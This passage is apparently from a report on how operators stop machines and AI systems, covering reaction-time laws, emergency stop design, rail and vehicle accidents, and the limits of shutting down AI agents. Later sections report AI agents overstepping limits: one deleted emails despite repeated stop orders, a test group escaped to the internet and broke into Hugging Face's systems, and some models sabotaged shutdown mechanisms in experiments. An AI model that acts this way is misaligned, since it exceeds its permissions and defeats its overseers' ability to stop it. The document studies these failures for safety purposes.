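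Grouping actions by risk is more promising. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing. Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, since the user can review and reverse them. Everything else, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project, goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to return to the user.

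An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went further than the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise overwriting its history.

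Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The gap supports using the classifier, but users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

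Risk grouping has a drawback that the numbers do not capture. A user who sees a prompt only after the agent has worked alone for half an hour has to reconstruct what it was doing, which is the out-of-the-loop problem that Endsley and Kiris found. A prompt for a rare, dangerous action should therefore state what will change, whether the user can undo it and which instruction the agent is treating as authorisation. The Citigroup trader's pop-up, with its hundreds of undifferentiated warnings, failed to state what would change.

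Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important points to make users think before continuing. They also want organisations to rotate overseers, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. Friction makes sense if it is rare. If every prompt requires a typed explanation, people will learn to paste the same sentence each time. Rotation needs enough qualified staff, so it isn't possible for a programmer working alone with an agent.

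For pilots, Blajev and Curtis prioritized automatic systems that warn the crew when an approach or landing is unstable. They thought these could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions, partly because a warning makes it harder for a captain to explain the problem away. The warnings still need criteria that pilots accept. If they sound during approaches that experienced crews know to be harmless, pilots will learn to distrust them, as people distrust other frequent false alarms.

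Blajev and Curtis also wanted managers to set targets for compliance and to follow up, without punishment, every approach that continued to an unstable landing. Targets could push crews into unnecessary go-arounds unless airlines first make the criteria more realistic. The case for follow-up is clearer because in many workplaces operators have to explain stopping a system but not wrongly letting it continue when no harm results. Reviewing risky continuations as well as needless stops removes that difference.

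A promise not to punish stopping works only if operators believe it. Managers can make it credible by judging a shutdown on what the operator knew at the time, and by paying for lost production from a budget outside the operator's unit. In the invented chemical plant, they would have to accept 19 needless shutdowns to prevent one explosion. They can still discipline people who stop a system as a prank. London's railway byelaws, for example, impose a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

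## Reaching and operating the control

An operator who has decided to intervene still has to pick the right control, reach it and operate it. This takes about a second with a familiar button at arm's length. It can take much longer, or fail, if the button is across the room or the command goes through software that doesn't carry it out.

### Choosing among controls

People react more slowly when they have more responses to choose from. The Hick–Hyman law, named after two psychologists who studied this in the 1950s, gives the average reaction time as

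RT = *a* + *b* log₂ *N*

where RT is the time from the signal to the start of the response and *N* is the number of equally likely alternatives. The constant *a* is the reaction time with only one alternative, and *b* is the time that each doubling of the alternatives adds. The term log₂ *N* measures the choice in bits, so two alternatives make one bit and 16 make four. Hick originally used *N* + 1 instead of *N*, but *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that more recent work uses the version above.

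Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton (2013) measured both constants in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*. Ten young adults and 14 older ones, with average ages of 26 and 78, faced a panel of 16 buttons arranged around a central one. Red lights showed the possible buttons, then a green light marked one of them, and the participant had to press the button opposite it. With one possible button, the young group took 0.31 seconds to react and the older group took 0.41. With 16, they took 0.60 and 0.95 seconds. The fitted value of *b* was 0.077 seconds per bit for the young group and 0.135 for the older group.

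In a pilot test, six young people pressed either the button that lit up or, under a deliberately awkward rule, the one opposite it. Each doubling of the number of equally likely alternatives (one bit) added 0.031 seconds to their response time when they pressed the lit button and 0.068 seconds when they pressed the opposite one. At those rates, sixteen alternatives instead of one would add about 0.12 seconds with the natural arrangement and 0.27 with the awkward one. Putting each stop button beside the machine it stops gives a similar benefit. Practice also helps. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of alternatives made no difference to how quickly well-trained people responded. Few operators, though, have practised an emergency stop that often.

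These differences are all fractions of a second, because the law applies to people who already know what each button does. An operator reading an unfamiliar menu is much slower. At half a second a line, finding the last of 20 commands takes 10 seconds.

### Reaching the control

Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, predicts how long a hand takes to reach a target. A common version is

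MT = *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W* + 1)

where MT is the movement time, *D* is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the target, and *W* is the target's width along the direction of movement. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the person and the kind of movement, and differ from those in the Hick–Hyman law. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, also in bits.

For a button 5 centimetres wide and 80 centimetres away, the index of difficulty in Fitts's law is log₂(80/5 + 1), or about 4.1 bits. With typical constants, such as 0.1 seconds and 0.15 seconds per bit, the reach takes about 0.7 seconds. Doubling the button's width or halving its distance lowers the index to 3.2 bits and saves about 0.14 seconds.

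Fitts originally used log₂(2*D*/*W*), which makes the same reach 5 bits. Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues used that version when they timed people sliding a stylus across a tablet. A 5-bit movement took the young group 0.40 seconds on average and the older group 0.60. Lunging at a button on a wall may take longer than moving a stylus, but both averages are well below one second.

An operator 10 metres from the button takes about 7.6 seconds to reach it at a usual walking pace, 6.8 at a medium pace and 5.8 at a fast one. These times are based on average speeds of 1.31, 1.47 and 1.72 metres per second from *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults* (Murtagh, Mair and colleagues, 2020), which combined 35 studies. A frightened operator may run, but may also have to go round the machine.

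Placement can therefore matter much more than button design. A better button could save at most the 0.7 seconds of the reach, while moving the button within arm's length saves nearly seven seconds. A designer who applied Fitts's law to the whole 10 metres would miss this. The formula would give 7.7 bits and a time of about 1.2 seconds, because it describes arm movements and has no term for walking.

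Placement also matters on a much smaller scale. Workers program an industrial robot with a teach pendant, a handheld control panel, often while standing within reach of the robot's arm. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) described an experiment at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Twelve men watched a robot repeat a task and pressed an emergency stop button when it moved erratically. The button was in one of ten places on the pendant and either half an inch or one inch across.

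The larger button was faster in every position, but never by more than 0.017 seconds. Moving a button of either size from the worst position to the best saved about 0.05 seconds. The best positions were on the front, where the hand could reach the button without changing direction. Collins recommended putting the emergency stop on the same face as the other keys and making it wider than half an inch.

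A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, which could matter to someone beside it, though the gain is small compared with a seven-second walk. The participants had also practised 20 stops and knew that the robot would malfunction. The timer started only when the hand left its resting place, so the results exclude the time participants took to notice the fault, which would probably be longer for a worker who did not expect one.

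### An AI agent that ignored its user

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, described being unable to stop OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat messages. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshot of the chat.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for permission before acting. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text. By Yue's account, the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails.

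At 6.00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it three times to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands to clear the inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she shut down the programs on that computer (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, 2026).

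Two control functions failed here. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it was lost when the software condensed the text. The stop command was a chat message, which works only if the software recognises it as one. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that recognised more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. It is unclear from the release notes whether her experience prompted the change.

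The new version still accepted a stop phrase only if it made up the whole message. This is reasonable, because an agent that halted at every "stop" would also halt when asked to book a hotel near a bus stop. But alarmed people don't word their messages carefully. Yue's other order was "Stop don't do anything", and a user who adds a few words of explanation may still get no response.

A separate stop button in the phone app would be more reliable if it shut down the agent's programs directly, because stopping the agent would not depend on how it interpreted a message. The button would still need a working connection between the phone and the computer. The approval requirement would also be safer outside the conversation, for example as an email account setting that blocks deletion until the user confirms it. This would add more prompts and could cause approval fatigue, so it makes sense to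 reserve the block for actions such as permanent or mass deletion.

### Force and extra steps

A control within reach can still be too stiff to move. At high speed, for example, the Boeing 737 MAX's hand-turned trim wheel can be too stiff for pilots to turn. Designers therefore have to choose an operating force that the weakest likely operator can manage, perhaps with one hand and in gloves.

Extra steps take time and give the operator more chances to slip. Suppose stopping a system takes four actions: unlocking a phone, opening an app, finding the right page and confirming the command. If each takes 1.5 seconds and goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, the sequence takes 6 seconds and the operator makes at least one slip in about 8 per cent of attempts. At the same rates, pressing a single button would take 1.5 seconds and go wrong 2 per cent of the time. In the NRC's formula, extra steps raise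 both the chance of running out of time and the chance of error.

Many of these steps have a purpose. The phone's lock keeps strangers from using the app, and the confirmation catches accidental presses. Both make more sense for starting a machine than for stopping it, so a designer can often keep them on the start command and remove them from the stop command. Removing them is harder to justify where an abrupt stop is dangerous, as at a refinery.

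### An emergency stop that failed

On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets of tile beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries loads around a factory or warehouse. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* relays the account in record 116785.015 of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Somebody had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet where the worker was standing and pinned her between two loads. A co-worker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, "but it failed", and the worker went to hospital with a dislocated and broken hip.

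The wording does not make clear whether the co-worker was unable to reach or push the button, or pushed it without stopping the vehicle. A better position or an easier button would fix the first problem, while the second would require testing and repairing the stop circuit. Even a working stop might have come too late, because the pallet had already pinned her when the co-worker reached for the button, and stopping a machine does not release someone it has trapped.

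The software change was the more important failure. Before it, the area was off limits to the vehicle, so the employee's safety did not depend on anyone reaching a button. The factory could have prevented the injury by checking who worked in the area before changing the software, or by adding sensors that stopped the vehicle from setting down a load in an occupied space. An emergency stop on the back of a moving vehicle is a poor substitute for either measure, because a rescuer may have to approach the hazard to use it.

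### Knowing whether the machine has stopped

Operators need to know whether a control has worked. Without confirmation, they may press it again, waste time looking for another control or walk up to a machine that is still live. Yue could at least see new commands appearing on the screen, but someone standing beside a motionless machine may be unable to tell whether it has shut down or is only waiting.

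A laser-guided vehicle killed a warehouse worker in Washington State as he cleared an obstacle. The vehicles there stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle, then started again as soon as the way was clear, unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. Under the manufacturer's manual, workers had to press it before clearing the obstacle, but nobody had put this vehicle into emergency-stop mode. According to FACE, a programme that investigates workplace deaths, the worker was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, to reach a piece of plastic. When he removed the plastic, the system reset and the forks came down on him.

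The vehicle carried signs warning workers not to stand under the forks, and FACE recommended better training about such hazards. Training should help, but workers would have to remember an extra step every time a vehicle halts, when it already looks safe. It would be better for the vehicle to stay stopped until somebody presses a restart button from where they can see that nobody is underneath. This would add only a few seconds, since a worker already has to walk to the vehicle to clear the obstacle.

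A confirmation signal can also mislead the operator. A lamp connected to the stop button shows only that somebody pressed the button. To show that the machine has stopped, the lamp has to take its signal from a sensor on the wheels or the motor. An app has the same problem if it displays "stop requested" in a way that users read as "stopped".

### Controls that people trigger by accident

A control that is easier to use is also easier to trigger by accident. OSHA's *Employee injured after accidentally activating machine* describes a case that the agency began inspecting in 1993. A machine that loaded parts onto a conveyor misloaded, and its operator stepped into its path. His leg tripped a lever, and the machine moved along its rail and pinned him against racks, cutting his thigh and putting him in hospital for two days. A guard over the lever or a lock that kept the machine off while anyone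 was in its path would have made this less likely. The lock would also protect a person whose colleague operated the lever by mistake.

An unexpected stop can injure people too. In May 2024 the emergency stop engaged on an industrial truck at a distribution centre in Colorado, and the operator fell and broke a hip, according to RecallCheck's *Medline Industries Distribution Center*. The account does not give the cause, which may have been a fault or a deliberate press. Where people ride on a machine, designers have to consider how abruptly it should stop as well as how easily someone can stop it.

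A hinged cover is a common compromise. The operator has to lift it first, which takes perhaps half a second. A cover is acceptable on a control that shuts down a data centre, but a poor choice on one that frees a hand from a press.

### The Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

The accelerator is the easiest control to reach in a car, and pressing it can override the car's automation and make the car go faster. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a person inside the house and slightly injuring the driver. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible for the car.

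The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on 15 July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour on a residential street with a limit of 30. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

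The findings don't establish why the driver pressed the pedal. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on, which is compatible with the data, since the driver had engaged the system and then overrode it. The driver also told police about passing out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* (2026). That article's summary says the NTSB concluded that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB page states that all aspects remain under investigation and that the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

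A driver may press the accelerator all the way down to escape danger, by mistaking it for the brake, or while unconscious. The pedal's position is the same in each case, which matters for the design of overrides. According to The Next Web, pressing the accelerator overrides Tesla's system at any moment. The usual argument for this is that a driver who is responsible for the car must be able to overrule software that hesitates, for example when it slows down in front of a fast-approaching lorry.

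A car could keep that ability but limit it. It could ignore a fully pressed accelerator when its cameras show the road ending, or cap the speed at some margin above the limit until the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. An unconscious driver could not release and press the pedal, and a driver who had confused the pedals would get a second chance to notice. These limits would sometimes be wrong, because a camera may misread a junction or a speed sign, and a car that does not accelerate on a level crossing could kill its driver. A speed cap is easier to defend than preventing the car from moving, because few emergencies on a 30-mile-an-hour street require driving at 70.

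### The three-position enabling switch

Robot makers have found a control that works even when the operator reacts without thinking. A worker programming a robot at close range holds an enabling switch on the teach pendant, and the robot can move only while the worker holds it. A Japanese survey that Collins cites found that a third of injuries involving robots happened during programming, and that erroneous robot movements caused half of those.

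A simple version of the switch has two positions. Squeezing it lets the robot move and letting go stops it, which protects a worker who drops the pendant or faints. But some people grip harder when startled, which would keep the robot moving. *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a page by IDEC, which makes the switches, explains that nobody can predict which way a startled person will react.

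The three-position switch makes both reactions stop the robot. On the pendant that Epson's *Enable Switch* describes, the positions have the names home, enabling and panic:

| Position | What the hand does | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Lets go | Cannot move |
| Enabling | Holds the switch in the middle | Can move |
| Panic | Squeezes hard | Stops |

When a worker who has squeezed the switch in panic loosens their grip, the switch also has to skip the middle position, or the robot could start moving again. The American robot safety standard ANSI/RIA R15.06 requires a three-position switch on pendants. *Operation of enabling switches* quotes a passage from the standard that refers to tests in which people in an emergency either released an object or held on tighter.

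Tran, Liu and colleagues (2015) observed the tighter grip directly in *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction*. People guided a robotic arm support along a path, and occasionally the robot suddenly pulled away from it. In the sample recording, the person's grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they began to push the robot back, and the delay was consistent across trials. Tran and colleagues concluded that the body had reacted before the person consciously acted. But the participants held a moving handle, so the result may not fully apply to someone holding a pendant while a robot moves nearby.

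The switch saves time because the worker's hand is already on it, so the worker doesn't have to choose a control or reach for one. A reflex can also stop the robot before the worker has understood what went wrong. If 30 per cent of startled workers squeezed and the rest let go, a two-position switch would leave the robot running in three emergencies out of ten, while a working three-position switch would stop it in all of them.

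A switch that must be held halfway protects people only when someone is holding it and reacts to the danger. It does not protect a colleague whom the worker has not seen. Holding the switch halfway for a long time is tiring, and a tired worker may be tempted to tape it in place, which defeats it. The switch suits robots better than cars or aircraft, because a robot arm can usually stop where it is without creating a new danger.

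### Wireless emergency stops

With a wireless emergency stop, the operator carries a handset with a red button, which removes the seven-second walk in the earlier example. The machine stops when someone presses the button, and also when the connection to the handset is lost. Relying on the button alone would be dangerous, because if the battery was flat or a steel rack blocked the signal, pressing it would have no effect and nobody would know in advance.

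Safety-rated wireless stop controls continuously send messages that allow the machine to keep running. The receiver stops the machine if no valid message arrives within a set time, so the machine stops when the operator presses the button, the battery goes flat, or the operator walks out of range.

The length of that wait is a compromise between avoiding needless stops and making genuine ones quickly. A handset that sends 20 messages a second sends 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 1 per cent are lost at random and the machine stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about 57 times a shift. If it stops after three, that falls to about once every two shifts, and after four, to about once in 175 shifts. Waiting for four messages instead of two delays a genuine stop by only a tenth of a second. Real radio interference tends to come in bursts, so designers may have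 to wait longer than this calculation suggests. Workers who suffer dozens of needless stops may leave the handset in a drawer and bypass the receiver.

The receiver must also respond only to the right handset. Each handset includes a unique code in every message, and the receiver paired with it ignores messages with any other code. Some systems require the operator to pair the two at close range, so that nobody can take control of a machine across the building by mistake.

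Pairing links each handset to one machine, but the operator also has to know which machine that is. In a hall with six identical vehicles and six identical handsets, somebody who grabs the nearest handset has a one in six chance of stopping the right vehicle. Matching numbers or colours on the handset and the machine help, as does a lamp on the machine that flashes when the operator picks up its handset. Herrmann similarly argues that when people use several automated software processes together, the interface should help them address the right one quickly.

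One button could instead stop every machine in the area. The operator would not have to identify which machine to stop, and so could not stop only the wrong one. However, each press would lose more production, which may make people slower to use the button, and stopping several machines suddenly may create new dangers. Stopping them all is usually the better choice for small vehicles that can safely stop anywhere.

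The red button on a handset that is switched off or unpaired still looks as if it works. In an emergency, a visitor may press the button on a handset in its charging stand and lose the seconds needed to reach a working stop. Manufacturers can light the button only while the handset is connected, and employers can store inactive handsets out of sight. People who are not carrying a handset still need fixed emergency stops.

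## What happens after the control is used

Pressing a stop button begins the last step of an intervention, the system's response. A saw blade may coast for half a minute, a high-speed train needs kilometres to brake, and a chemical plant can take hours to shut down. Afterwards people have to keep the stopped system harmless, do its work another way and decide when to restart it. An intervention can fail at any of these points, even if the operator pressed the right button in time.

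### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Example of a suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | A light conveyor that stops almost at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | A heavy roller that its motor can slow down |
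| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | A robot arm that pauses while holding a load |

Category 0 prevents the motor from braking, although it looks like the most cautious option. If a heavy printing roller coasts for 30 seconds without power but its motor could stop it in 3, a worker with a sleeve caught in the roller is much better off with category 1. Controlled braking relies on the motor and its electronics, so the machine also needs a timer that cuts the power if the braking fails. After a category 2 stop, a fault could set the machine moving again, and the standard accepts only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop.

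### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

A chemical plant uses power to keep heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If all the equipment shut down at once, the cooling could stop while the reaction continued.

Take an invented reactor that holds 10 tonnes of liquid and produces 500 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling pump removes. If warming a kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes 2 kilojoules, the liquid would start to warm by 1.5 degrees a minute without the pump. A dangerous temperature 40 degrees higher would seem to be 27 minutes away. But reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heat output doubles with every 10 degrees, the time is

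*t* = (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁴) / 1.5 ≈ 9 minutes

This estimate leaves out the heat that escapes through the walls and the chemicals that are gradually used up, both of which would give the operators more time. Even so, a switch that cut all the power could turn a working plant into an emergency. The operators should first close the valve that feeds in raw material and keep the pump running until the reaction dies down.

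Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Part of it is usually automatic. Sensors detect that a measurement has crossed its limit, and a controller moves the valves in a set order. Designers commonly choose valves that also move to their safe positions if they lose power or signal, and add relief valves and physical containment in case the controller fails. The plant can still have one red button, provided it starts the sequence instead of cutting the power. The operator then doesn't have to remember the order, but the time required includes the whole sequence.

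### Stopped but not safe

A stopped system is in a safe state if it poses no unacceptable danger. That depends on its surroundings and on what is holding it still.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Perez recounts that the driver applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which need a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The lead locomotive then caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. This was the right response to the fire, but it left no locomotive supplying the air brakes, and the pressure leaked away. Just before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

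Sometimes the nearest safe place to stop is further along the route. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a current British train, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out. The alarm does not apply the brakes itself. Continuing makes sense in a tunnel full of smoke, but passengers may conclude that the alarm is broken. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A short announcement that staff had received the alarm might have kept them on the train.

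A driverless car also needs somewhere safe to stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic. When its software cannot work out what to do, a car is less likely to hit anyone if it stands still. But it blocks the vehicles behind it, possibly including a fire engine, and has no driver to move it to the kerb.

Remote staff can help one stuck car fairly quickly, but a power cut can affect many cars at once. If ten remote workers each need a minute per car, a single stuck car waits about a minute, but if 300 cars stop together, the last one waits half an hour. Companies could shorten the queue by having cars pull over by themselves, but a car would then be moving when it may not be interpreting its surroundings correctly. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over.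 California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis.

### The Urda rail collision

On 28 October 2026, one train ran into the back of another near Urda, in the province of Toledo, while the Madrid to Seville high-speed line was in fallback operation.

The most reliable account comes from AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigation authority, which published a first note the day after the accident. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises it. The line's automatic protection system, LZB, normally sends each train its permitted speed and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. LZB failed at 08:31, and trains then ran on lineside signals while controllers and drivers exchanged instructions in written messages. At 08:53 an AVE, a high-speed train of the state operator Renfe, struck an Iryo train standing at the entry signal for Urda station. The AVE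 was carrying 386 people and the Iryo 152. AITAT estimated the impact speed at 160 to 200 kilometres per hour.

The provisional toll was 69 dead and more than 200 injured. *One month since the Urda tragedy* (Bustos, 2026) reports that a month later the death toll was unchanged and about 20 people were still in hospital. AITAT said that a chain of failures, instructions and actions had led to the collision, and that the barriers that should have prevented it had not operated. It drew no final conclusions and had not yet interviewed any drivers or controllers.

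In recordings described in Diario de Navarra's *Los audios del accidente de tren en Urda* (2026), the controller told the AVE's driver to resume with "marcha normal", or normal running. The driver asked whether that was right, and the controller said yes. laSexta's *Los controladores de Atocha ordenaron al AVE seguir el protocolo equivocado* (2026) compared the instruction with Renfe's rule book and concluded that the controllers had applied the wrong procedure. The correct one would have required the driver to run on sight as far as the next station signal.

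Running on sight means going slowly enough to stop within the stretch of track the driver can see. *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026) reports that a high-speed train needs at least two kilometres to stop from 200 kilometres per hour. At the same braking rate, a train travelling at 40 kilometres per hour would need about 80 metres. Running on sight therefore protects a train even when nobody has noticed another one ahead.

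*Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes a preliminary reconstruction of the AVE's movements. Controllers sent the permission at 08:36, but the first clear sign of movement came at 08:43, so the train was probably stationary for about seven of the 17 minutes before the crash. At 08:51 it was travelling at 236 kilometres per hour, almost eight kilometres from the Iryo.

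The Iryo's driver had reported that she could not get her train moving again. According to Diario de Navarra, she told controllers she was still stationary 12 minutes after the AVE received its instruction. If that is measured from 08:36, about five minutes remained before the collision. On Igea's figures, the AVE needed less than three kilometres to stop even at 08:51, so an order to brake would still have been in time. But someone had to connect her report with the permission given to the AVE's driver. In November, Telecinco's *La caja negra del Iryo revela que la maquinista intentó contactar* (2026) reported that the Iryo's recorder showed she had tried several times to reach the control centre before the collision.

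According to Igea, at least five people in the control centre at Madrid's Atocha station should have been monitoring the trains or the track. Igea asked why no alarm had gone off there. The alarms may have depended on the system that failed, or there may have been no alarm for this situation during fallback operation. At the end of October, RTVE's *Por qué reanudó la marcha el AVE* (2026) still listed the failure of the safety systems and the reason the AVE set off among the unanswered questions. By then, the controller who gave the instruction had declined to make a statement to the Civil Guard, according to Redondo's *El controlador de Atocha que ordenó que el AVE continuara* (2026).

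Another driver refused the same kind of instruction. Sáiz-Pardo reports that AITAT and the Civil Guard confirmed the refusal. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reports that Spain's transport minister said controllers accepted the driver's objection. The AVE's driver had also questioned the instruction, but only by asking the controller to confirm it. A controller who has chosen the wrong procedure will probably confirm it, so asking adds little protection. Comparing the instruction with the rule book is a better check because the controller's mistake does not affect the rule book. The AVE's driver was not necessarily at fault, since the two drivers may have had different information.

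The fallback seems to have worked the night before the crash. El Español's *Un AVE quedó parado a menos de 1 km* (2026) reported that LZB also failed then and held a train for 11 minutes less than a kilometre from the later crash site. The train then travelled slowly for six kilometres and accelerated only near the point where it was due to regain the LZB signal. A lack of recent experience with LZB failures on the line therefore does not obviously explain the crash, although different staff may have been on duty.

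Railways once protected a stalled train without relying on a controller. Perez quotes an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway that required the guard to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A following train set them off with its wheels and had to stop. If the driver then received no further signal, he had to assume there was danger. This became impractical as trains got faster. At 236 kilometres per hour, a train braking at the rate implied by Igea's figures needs about 2.7 kilometres to stop. A guard walking at a medium pace would take half an hour to cover that distance, and only 22 minutes passed at Urda between the failure and the crash. Radio is much quicker, but it protects the train only if someone answers and then stops the traffic behind.

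AITAT is still investigating. On 2 December the line was still closed, and El Español reported that the authority had sent aviation and maritime specialists to Urda because its railway branch was short of staff.

### Why stopping an AI agent can be incomplete

An AI agent may have no single control that stops everything it has started. Suppose an agent that runs a small online shop has ordered goods from a supplier, scheduled a price change for midnight and given a task to a second agent. If the owner shuts the first agent down, the supplier still has the order, the price still changes at midnight and the second agent keeps working.

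This happens because an agent has several parts. A language model produces text, such as a request to send an email. A separate program holds the password to the email account and carries out the request. The model and the program often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt such a system, each with gaps.

| Place of interruption | What it stops | What may continue |
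|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions | Instructions already sent |
| The connection to a tool or service | Use of that connection | Attempts to reach the same goal by another route |
| The server that runs the program | That copy of the program | Another copy started elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's answers | The program and any tasks it has begun |
| The processors | Computing on those processors | Work on other equipment |
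| The electricity supply | The equipment it feeds | Effects in other systems |

Cutting the power may also destroy the records that investigators need to work out what the agent did. Stopping the agent in any of these ways does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a record the agent has already changed.

Control can be divided between companies, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a test of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down.

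Some models also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. In different tests that used realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. An agent that obeys every stop command is not necessarily safe either. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match its owner's.

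### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and gave the rest to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which worked without access to each other's answers. The models coded each incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

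In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall bumped into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies and other private organisations made 76 of them, regulators and governments 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 were real-time technical stops, the type closest to a stop button, and that number is probably too low because successful stops are under-reported.

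In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used a stop that already existed. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but people lacked either the authority to use or require it or the technology to carry it out.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
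| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Of the 51 physical cases that lacked technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of these concerned self-harm or harmful medical advice. Among systems that act with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. Only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots, so the data provide little evidence about the agents that people now use for office work and programming.

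Using language models made it possible to code every incident and record a reason for each decision. But the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in only 80 per cent of the incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez reviewed 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding of 5. No second team of people coded the incidents for comparison.

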